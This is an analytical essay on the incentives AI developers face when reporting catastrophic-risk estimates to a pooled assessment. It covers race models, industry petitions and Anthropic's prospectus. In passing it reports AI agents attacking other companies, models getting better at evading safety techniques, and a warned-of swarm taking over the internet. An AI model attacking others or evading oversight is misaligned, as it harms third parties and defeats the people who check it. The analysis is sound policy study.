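Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains instead that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military AI systems being used to kill people. The Associated Press report also lists surveillance, data centres' environmental impact and uncontrolled hacking as neglected subjects. Hacking is an odd item to include, because Amodei's essay is largely about a hacking incident. Shoker's point about military AI is stronger, since the essay's three-step plan is about other dangers. But a company can neglect one danger without exaggerating another, so even if Shoker is right, the companies' estimates of catastrophic risk could be honest.

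Some of the accusers have interests of their own. Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have spread the claim that safety concerns are a corporate trick. Johnston acknowledges that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scrutiny. If a motive were enough to discredit a statement, readers would have to reject both the warnings and the accusations.

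### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), who has long taken AI risk seriously, says in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the theories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false". The essay argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid.

The main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander reports that most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

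These answers make it very hard to believe that AI companies invented the risk. But they don't show that outsiders are "just as" worried as company staff, because Alexander gives no matching figures for the staff. The question, as Alexander quotes it, also has no deadline, whereas Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. A researcher could see a 10 percent chance of extinction this century and still think Amodei's timetable is absurd.

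Survey answers also depend on wording. When Grace's group surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the share who gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10 percent chance ranged from about 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Hinton only since 2023, when he left Google after ten years, though leaving to speak freely arguably makes his warning more credible. LeCun runs an AI company valued at $3 billion and isn't worried. If alarm were mainly a sales technique, LeCun would be the most likely of the three to use it.

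The evidence on the leaders' early views is strong, at least for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, and others. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might avert an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

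Amodei therefore didn't make up the idea of coordination to help Anthropic's share sale. But someone can hold a sincere belief for thirteen years and still distort a particular estimate when a lot of money depends on it. Suppose Amodei thought some risk was 10 percent in 2013 and still does. Nothing written in 2013 would prevent him from reporting it as 5 percent or 20 percent now.

Altman's statements show how much one person's emphasis on risk can vary. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In April 2026 he mocked a rival's warning as marketing, and by September he was issuing warnings too. Some of the change was surely a response to the attacks OpenAI's own agents had made on other companies over the summer. Still, someone who knew only his 2015 views would have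 had trouble predicting what he would say in April or September 2026.

Alexander calls the supposed plots "incredibly dumb", and events offer some support. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would devastate the companies' business. The Trump administration, meanwhile, refused to consider a slowdown, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Neither position would give a company the favorable rules it might hope to gain by spreading fear.

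But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy that looks foolish to policymakers may work with investors. The argument also applies only to a deliberate plot. A company could drift towards alarming language because journalists repeat it and recruits respond to it, without anyone planning to. Alexander's evidence refutes the theory that executives made up the danger, but it can't rule out ordinary exaggeration of a danger they believe in.

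### Employees who leave

An employee who gives up money to issue a warning is more credible than an executive who might profit from one. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later dropped the demand, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that he denied the fears were a "marketing stunt". Alexander writes that he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. The interview gives no amount. He still held equity in OpenAI,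 his previous employer, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. However, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to protect that stake.

A rough calculation shows why the sacrifice matters. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a speaker believes in the danger. Suppose also that 90 percent of executives who believe in it would issue a warning, as would 60 percent of those who don't, because warning helps the company. An executive's warning then raises the reader's confidence only to 60 percent. If 2 percent of employees who believe in the danger would resign in protest and give up their equity, but only 0.1 percent of those who don't would do so, a resignation raises the reader's confidence to about 95 percent.

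Even if an employee who resigns over AI risk is sincere, the resignation is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. A company with thousands of employees will have a few who are far more worried than the rest, and they are the most likely to resign. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a safety-minded company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and didn't resign, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That last remark is unlikely to have been marketing, since it came two months before a share sale.

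Coxon's interview is also more favourable to Anthropic than his posts were. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what racing would do in future. He did notice what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff might sincerely overestimate the danger from rivals, and their risk estimates for other companies' models would then be too high in a pooled assessment.

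### Warning and racing at once

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies and campaigns about AI risk, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that people could lose control of such systems or that a few could use them to gain too much power. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the company's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless.

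The signatories disagree about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who also signed, founded a movement to speed up technological progress. Several signatories run or have founded AI companies. They share an objection to Anthropic's conduct, which doesn't require them to agree on whether its warnings are too strong. Someone like Soares condemns the company for racing to build AI because he thinks the warnings are true.

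Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, had raised a similar objection in September, calling Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and finding no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down. One could infer from this that the company doesn't really believe its warnings, since people who expect their work to cause a disaster usually slow down or stop.

Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence of how much it believes its own warnings. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, firms can keep racing even though they expect to end up worse off, and a company could act as Anthropic has whether it believed all of its warnings or only half of them. Anthropic's conduct does suggest that it would accept a good deal of risk before stopping alone. Under a rule that delayed only Anthropic, that willingness would give it a reason to report a low risk estimate for its own AI model.

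### From public warnings to a confidential figure

A public warning such as Amodei's essay could influence legislators, investors, job applicants, Anthropic's own staff and the leaders of rival companies, but none of them can delay a release just because of what it says. A confidential pool has one main audience, whose response might cost the company six months of sales. A risk figure submitted to the pool might also bear little resemblance to the chief executive's essay if someone like Hubinger drafts it and lawyers edit it.

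Most public warnings also concern something different from what a pooled assessment would measure. In June, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm might soon be able to take over the internet. These statements are consistent because Anthropic was describing how one model behaved in its tests, while Amodei was describing what more capable systems, from any company, might do within a year. Anthropic could therefore have given a pooled assessment an honest low figure for Mythos 5 even while its chief executive was publicly warning of serious danger.

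The period also matters, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers a decade. If the risk were exactly 10 percent and spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of catastrophe in any six months would be about 0.5 percent, far below a 5 percent trigger. Hubinger may well think that most of the danger comes later, which would make the figure for the next six months even lower.

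## How do race position and the size of the lead change the direction?

A company that leads its rivals by two months could lose first place during a six-month delay, while one that leads by 18 months would lose sales but stay in front. What a developer reports should therefore depend on the size of the lead as well as on who is leading.

Of the four formal models discussed below, only Haotian Ding's covers what a developer reports. The other three cover how fast developers work and how much safety they give up for speed, so any conclusion about reporting drawn from them is an inference.

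### When a warning helps a rival

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has just tested its own system. If the tests produce verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability, the laboratory can publish a warning or stay silent. It can't exaggerate, because it has to show the evidence, so it can mislead others only by withholding a true finding.

When a laboratory publishes a warning, defenders use it to fix the weakness, which makes an accident less likely and so benefits the laboratory too. But a rival also reads the warning. It contains no technical instructions or performance scores, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival concludes that the laboratory is probably further along than it had thought. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings forward its next big research investment.

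In Ding's numerical example, publishing is worth 4 to the laboratory, counting the fixes and any outside reward. The work of validating the evidence and removing details that attackers could use subtracts an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, while a less advanced one loses 1 because it has less of a lead to protect.

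The rival gains 10 by speeding up if the sender is advanced, and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if it knows the danger is real, because rushing could then cause an accident that hurts both laboratories. After a warning, speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 60 percent chance that the sender is advanced.

Advanced laboratories make 70 percent of the dangerous findings. If they published as readily as less advanced laboratories, 70 percent of warnings would come from them, and the rival would always speed up. But if the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would publish only when its costs were below 1, and a less advanced laboratory only when its costs were below 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better to keep to its schedule.

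In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 60.61 percent of warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose about 1.82 if it publishes. It publishes only when doing so costs less than 2.18, and so reports 18.18 percent of its dangerous findings. A less advanced laboratory reports 28.28 percent. Exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so the rival does equally well whether it speeds up or not. If publishing costs 3, a less advanced laboratory issues a warning, but an advanced one with the same evidence of danger does not.

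This kind of silence would make the pooled risk estimate too low, and the missing evidence would come disproportionately from the most advanced systems.

Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings doesn't necessarily make an accident less likely. If the return from publishing rises from 4 to 7, advanced laboratories report a third of their dangerous findings and the others report half, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. The chance of an accident is then about 0.08 percentage points higher than if nobody could issue warnings, whereas at a return of 4 it is about 0.02 points lower. Ding also shows that if laboratories get no outside reward and publish only to prevent an accident that would hurt them, their warnings always reduce the risk on balance.

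If laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival finding out, the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, even assuming the resulting fixes are only two-thirds as effective. Some advanced laboratories switch to this confidential channel, and the rival speeds up after only 8.33 percent of public warnings. Advanced laboratories now report 31.25 percent of their dangerous findings across both channels, and the other laboratories report 32.64 percent, so the difference almost disappears.

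Ding doesn't discuss pools, but this has a fairly direct implication for their design. If members can read one another's submissions, a leading developer has the same reason to keep quiet as it would in public. It has less reason if an outside evaluator collects the findings and passes them only to people who can fix the problem. Even then, if a published average jumped soon after a developer finished training a new model, rivals would have a strong hint about what that developer had reported.

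These results depend on the rival being able to catch up. Ding notes in a footnote that if the advanced laboratory's lead were insurmountable, news of its progress would discourage the rival from investing. The selection would then reverse, and advanced laboratories would have more reason than others to publish. Ding doesn't work through this case, but cites two other papers from 2026 on firms that announce progress to deter competitors. A laboratory that is barely ahead may therefore hide a dangerous finding that it would be willing to publicise if it were far ahead.

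AI companies may speed up when they hear that a rival has made progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, but public records can't show whether the warning was the reason.

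Anthropic published some of Mythos Preview's benchmark results along with the warning, so its rivals didn't have to guess how capable the model was. When a company already advertises a model's abilities, a warning reveals little more to rivals. Companies probably have the strongest incentive to withhold warnings about systems they have kept secret, which may also be the most important ones to include in a pooled assessment.

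### Why a leader might pause while its rival races

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Both firms know how dangerous the technology is, and neither reports anything. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed, from a complete pause to the maximum.

Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, which is slower than the fastest rate at which a firm can improve its capability. If the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

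The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race worth exactly what it is really worth to the firms. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of a firm's top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. When both firms slow down, each loses profit from its own slower growth but gains some from its rival's, so slowing costs it α − β. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α.

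If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, and they can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety. When it is above 1, constant racing at full speed isn't stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible. Each firm will race if it expects the other to keep racing, although both would be better off keeping pace with safety.

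In this model, the leader may pause while the follower races. Danger depends only on the more capable firm's position, so the follower adds no risk until it catches up. If the leader pauses, it waits for both safety and the follower to catch up, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety does. The follower has a reason to hurry because a wide gap makes the leader less willing to wait.

The leader will pause only if it believes that the follower will slow down once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.3448 (relative to its initial profits) by racing and 0.3396 by pausing and then resuming the race, because pausing gives away its lead for a short period of safety. The leader also keeps racing if safety is too far behind, since it would lose too much by waiting and the technology it has already built would remain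 dangerous in the meantime.

Firms find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their progress. Suppose rivals see a firm's models only at release, six months after the firm builds them. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. When the hazard is moderate, firms can keep pace with safety only if this delay is short enough, but when it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can do so whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on internal progress before release.

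If the firms are less sure of the danger than Fudenberg and Koh assume, this also suggests how they might report it. Suppose two firms are level and the true hazard is 0.9. If one could persuade the other that it was 1.1, the other would no longer expect a flat-out race to last. A firm would therefore have a reason to overstate the risk if it wanted both to slow down, or if it planned to keep racing in secret while its rival slowed down. An evaluator inside both companies could tell these motives apart, but someone reading only the firms' risk estimates could not.

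### Learning how close the rivals are

A pool that shared its members' findings would also reveal how advanced each member was. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that preceded a 2024 journal article, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) examine how such knowledge affects a race. Like Fudenberg and Koh, they model only conduct.

Two players, who may be firms or states, each decide how much performance to sacrifice for safety. In the simplest version, complete safety reduces performance by one unit, the more capable player always wins, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. The players also care how badly they lose, and this rivalry is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is 0.9 and both players know the gap in capability between them, the formulas imply that the chance of disaster is 1 − (gap / 0.9). A leader ahead by 0.09 takes a 90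 percent risk, and one ahead by 0.45 takes a 50 percent risk. A leader ahead by 0.9 or more can choose complete safety and still win.

An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that races are often more dangerous when players know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, this knowledge often makes the race safer, because players who learn they are far apart become much more careful, although those who learn they are close still cut corners.

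In Ding's model, by contrast, the rival speeds up when it learns that the other laboratory is ahead. That rival can still catch up, whereas the players who relax in Emery and colleagues' model have learned that the result is hardly in doubt. In both models, a leader with a narrow lead has reason to worry about what its rival might learn, while a leader with a large lead may want its rival to know about it. This is an inference, since the players in Emery and colleagues' model don't choose what to reveal.

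*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rival states, finds that a follower may take more risk while it is behind than after it catches up, so a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. In one numerical example, a follower that deploys its best technology while behind runs an 11 percent risk of disaster. Once it has caught up, it understands the technology better and can deploy something equally powerful at a 1 percent risk.

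Followers gamble in this way only when they would hate to lose and their inferior technology has a decent chance of winning. Otherwise the follower waits, and the race is safer than if the two were level. The most dangerous follower is therefore one that is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners. The leader may then take more risks itself, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

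Emery and colleagues assume that safety always costs performance, and that being more capable doesn't make a system easier to control. Stafford and colleagues assume that a developer, as it advances, learns how to make a given level of capability safer. If Stafford and colleagues' assumption is right for AI, a follower's convenient claim that it needs to catch up to be safe might be partly true.

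A follower tempted to gamble would have a strong reason to understate its own system's risk if a high estimate would stop it. It would also benefit from a high estimate of the leader's risk. But rival companies may fear losing less than rival states do. A company that comes second in AI can still make a lot of money, so its temptation to gamble is probably weaker unless it is close to running out of funds.

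### Four positions compared

The table applies the earlier break-even formula, (C − G)/L, to developers at different distances from one another. As before, the pool triggers a six-month delay at 5 percent, L is 100, and one developer's report decides whether the delay happens. The figures for C and G are invented. When everyone waits, each developer holds its next model for six months after finishing it, so the order of release doesn't change.

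| Who reports | Who waits | C | G | Break-even risk | When it misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 18 months ahead | Leader alone | 6 | 0 | 6% | Understates between 5% and 6% |
| Leader, 2 months ahead | Leader alone | 15 | 0 | 15% | Understates between 5% and 15% |
| Follower, 2 months behind | Leader alone | 0 | 10 | Below zero | Overstates at any estimate under 5% |
| Follower, 18 months behind | Leader alone | 0 | 1 | Below zero | Overstates at any estimate under 5% |
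| Leader, 18 months ahead | Everyone | 6 | 1 | 5% | Never |
| Leader, 2 months ahead | Everyone | 15 | 12 | 3% | Overstates between 3% and 5% |
| Follower, 2 months behind | Everyone | 13 | 5 | 8% | Understates between 5% and 8% |
| Follower, 18 months behind | Everyone | 8 | 1 | 7% | Understates between 5% and 7% |

The leader 18 months ahead has little reason to misreport under either rule. If it waits, it loses six months of sales from its new model, but nobody can overtake it in that time, so it gains almost nothing when its rivals wait too. The leader only two months ahead would probably lose first place if it waited alone, but would keep it if everyone waited. This gives it a strong reason to understate the risk under the first rule and some reason to overstate it under the second.

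Both followers want a high figure when only the leader has to wait, but the close follower would take the lead, while the distant one would still be a year behind. If misreporting carried an expected penalty of 3, the distant follower would tell the truth whenever it believed the risk was below 2 percent. The close follower would exaggerate anyway, because it gains at least 10.

A rule for "everyone" may also fail to stop a distant follower, because its models are the least likely to count as similar to the dangerous one.

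A small change to the rule can reverse the result in a close race. Suppose nobody may release a new model for the next six months, but research continues. The leader finishes its model now and the close follower finishes two months later, but both release on the same day, so the leader loses its head start. If G falls from 12 to 5 for the leader and rises from 5 to 12 for the follower, the leader's break-even risk becomes 10 percent and the follower's becomes 1 percent. The leader now understates the risk and the follower overstates it, although the rule applies equally to everyone.

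A large lead makes a developer more willing to wait only if the delay is short compared with the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause can last until its rival has caught up completely, and a delay that long would erase even an 18-month lead. If C rose from 6 to 20 as a result, a leader that had to wait alone would want to understate any risk between 5 and 20 percent.

Ding's findings change the comparison again, because a delay on releases doesn't stop rivals from speeding up their research. Suppose a high report reveals that the leader is advanced. If the narrow leader loses 2 from its rivals' response, its break-even risk when everyone waits rises from 3 to 5 percent, and it no longer has a reason to exaggerate. If the same report instead discourages the rivals of a leader that is far ahead, and that leader gains 2, its break-even risk falls from 5 to 3 percent, and it gains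 a reason to exaggerate. The laboratories in Ding's model can't exaggerate, so this calculation combines two models with different assumptions and is at best suggestive.

### How well the pattern fits real conduct

Elon Musk's behaviour in 2023 looks like that of a distant follower. He signed an open letter, published that March, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month, and announced it in July. The pause would formally have applied to everyone, but xAI had no model close to GPT-4. It could have spent the six months hiring staff and buying chips while OpenAI held off training a more powerful model.

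But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a company that was behind in the race. Many who signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, had no competing laboratory that could gain from it. Musk also kept issuing warnings after xAI was announced, telling American senators in September 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*). His position in the race may have affected which remedy he supported, but it doesn't explain why he was worried.

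The later conduct of Musk's company, xAI, fits Stafford and colleagues' account of a follower that cuts corners. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler and attacked Jews, Fortune (2025) judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his eagerness to catch up with OpenAI. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, a year later, he proposed that leading companies review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort. Such reviews would be close to a pooled assessment and would give followers a chance to exaggerate the danger of the leader's next model.

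Musk's interests had become more complicated by then. The Miami Herald relayed a report that Anthropic was paying roughly $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre controlled by Musk's company SpaceX. A halt to Anthropic's work might help xAI catch up, but SpaceX could also lose a very large customer. Fudenberg and Koh write that Musk supported Amodei's call in September to slow the whole field, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A follower that expected an equal delay to keep it behind should have been less enthusiastic.

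*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by employees of AI companies, offers a broader test. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and Willison later counted 1,324. They asked the American government to help develop the means for a slowdown, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

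Support for the petition was greatest at the two companies usually considered the leaders. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub on July 28 had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. None gave xAI as their employer. Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic, so the difference in the share of staff who signed is even greater. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to catch up, disagreed with the petition and argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions".

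This is roughly what one would expect if leaders liked equal delays and followers didn't. The leaders had also just been delayed without their rivals. Nolan reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they judged its capabilities to be similar. Either company would have preferred a common set of rules to being delayed alone.

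The signatories may instead have been responding to new evidence. OpenAI had revealed its agents' attack on other companies only a week before they published the statement, and no company's place in the race had changed much in that week. But Axios notes that Anthropic had already called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause, so the attack can't explain everything. Anthropic's appeal to people who already worry about AI may explain a lot of the rest.

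Some of the signatories don't fit the pattern. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed a statement that Zuckerberg opposed. So did John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company with no lead to protect. Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The list also includes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October. These people were hardly signing to protect their employers' market position. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories also wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, which would destroy any leader's business.

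The leading companies supported restraint less when it had no fixed end. In October 2025, another public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that a few staff members at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese company behind the American leaders, signed. Nobody signed from DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud division, which were in much the same position, or from Meta or xAI. Most of the distant followers therefore didn't ask for a ban, although they may have something to gain from stopping the leaders.

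In August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier AI companies (Fortune, 2026). This is another awkward case, because rules that bind only frontier companies would seem to hurt a leader. But if such a rule also stops OpenAI and Google, it stops the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic. A leader can exempt companies that are too far behind to catch up during the delay without losing its lead. For Anthropic, the rule would therefore be much closer to everyone waiting than to Anthropic waiting alone.

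None of these public positions required a company to give a probability. The closest case to a risk report was OpenAI's response to the July attack. Several outside safety experts believed the incident might have crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it could build better controls. Only OpenAI would have had to pause. On July 29, the day Altman told reporters that slowing down was in everyone's interest, Nolan wrote that OpenAI still hadn't confirmed whether it had met the threshold. That silence is consistent with a leader trying to avoid a delay of its own, but also with a company that hadn't finished its investigation.

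## How does the way a company earns money affect its report?

A six-month delay could cost Anthropic much more than Google, even if the two companies were equally far ahead in AI development. Google would still earn money from advertising, while Anthropic has little to sell except access to its models.

### Living off the newest model

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for the use of closed models, which run on servers the companies control. If a finding of high risk stopped only one of them from releasing a new model, its subscribers could keep paying for the older one, but those who wanted the best model might leave, and the company's bills wouldn't shrink. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's contracts for computing power and leased equipment come to hundreds of billions of dollars, although its customers can cut their use fairly quickly.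 Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a missed obligation could trigger defaults elsewhere.

With commitments like these, a delay can cost a company much more than the lost sales. The leader in the earlier example is worth 100 and loses 12 by waiting alone. If the lost sales also caused a default that cost it another 8, its break-even risk would rise from 12 to 20 percent. A company that depends on its newest model should therefore have a strong reason to understate that model's risk when its competitors don't have to wait.

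An equal delay for its rivals could reverse this, as it does for any narrow leader. Loyal customers could too. If they were loyal enough that the company lost only 4 by waiting, its break-even risk would be 4 percent, just under the 5 percent trigger, and it would have a slight reason to overstate the risk.

### When AI is one business among many

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Suppose a conglomerate like these is worth 1,000 and its AI business is the same size as the leader in the earlier example. Waiting alone still costs it 12, but a catastrophe could cost it 1,000, because victims can sue it for everything it owns. Its break-even risk is therefore only 1.2 percent. In theory, it would exaggerate any risk between 1.2 and 5 percent to protect the rest of the company.

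This holds only while AI is a sideline. If people start asking a rival's chatbot the questions they used to type into Google, a delay also reduces search advertising revenue. With a C of 60, the break-even risk is 6 percent, and the conglomerate understates any risk between 5 and 6 percent. The staff who write the report probably also work in the AI division, and their careers depend more on its next release than on the advertising business.

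A conglomerate may say very little about catastrophic risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company in the sample mentioned racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, a risk that experts in a companion survey had ranked among the most severe.

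The sample leaves out companies that weren't publicly listed at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't show whether conglomerates disclose less than specialised labs do. A company that mostly sells advertising may also have left misalignment out of its annual report because its lawyers judged it too small a matter for investors, rather than because the company estimated the risk to be low.

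### Models that nobody can recall

For years Meta released the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could download and modify. Users of such models can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a copy that turns out to be dangerous. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that safeguards can do little when they depend on the developer's control.

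A closed developer can use a six-month delay to improve its filters. An open-weight developer gains less from the delay, since users may remove any filters it adds, and a finding of high risk could amount to a lasting ban on publishing that model's weights. If the developer would lose 4 from a six-month delay and 30 from a ban, its break-even risk rises from 4 to 30 percent. It should therefore have a stronger incentive than most developers to understate the risk of its own model. After the weights are released, delay can no longer help, and reporting a danger mainly invites lawsuits and stricter treatment of the next model, so the developer also has a reason to withhold what it learns then.

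A low figure from an open-weight developer may still be honest. If equally capable weights are already circulating, one more release adds little risk.

An open-weight developer's incentive to understate risk reverses when the pool is assessing a closed model made by the leader, because the developer would gain if that model were held back. The incentive also weakens if the developer stops publishing its best work. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

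Some companies can profit from open models without building them. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Hugging Face among the founders of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promises to build and share open tools for responsible AI. If a pool took evidence from suppliers as well as developers, Nvidia would have a reason to play down the danger of open weights, and perhaps of AI generally.

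### Reputation and the stock market

Some of Anthropic's customers and staff chose it because they think it is careful. If they learned it had submitted a false figure, it would lose more than a company that nobody expected to be very candid. In the earlier example, a leader that must wait alone can gain at most 7 by understating, so an expected penalty of 8 would keep it honest.

But customers who care about safety also want a safe product. If a published low figure brought in extra sales worth 2, the same company would understate any risk between 5 and 6 percent despite the penalty. The company would also benefit if its rivals looked careless. So a reputation for safety should make a company more candid about its own model when the figure is confidential and an evaluator can check it. It should also make the company more inclined to overstate the risk of other companies' models, whether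 or not those conditions hold.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts that Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up business over how people use its models, but the dispute wasn't about reporting a risk estimate, and a six-month delay would probably cost far more.

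That warning to investors comes from the prospectus Anthropic made public on October 26, 2026. The company also warned there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its staff share the concern. It wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

A company selling shares has a legal reason to warn investors about such risks. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and their case is weaker if the company warned them. According to Mills' figures, Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public in 2012. However, the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, is 50,400 words long.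 Modern legal habit therefore explains much of the length, though not the references to human extinction.

Securities law requires a company to describe its material risks but not to put a probability on each one, so Anthropic could report a very low probability of catastrophe from its next model without contradicting its alarming prospectus.

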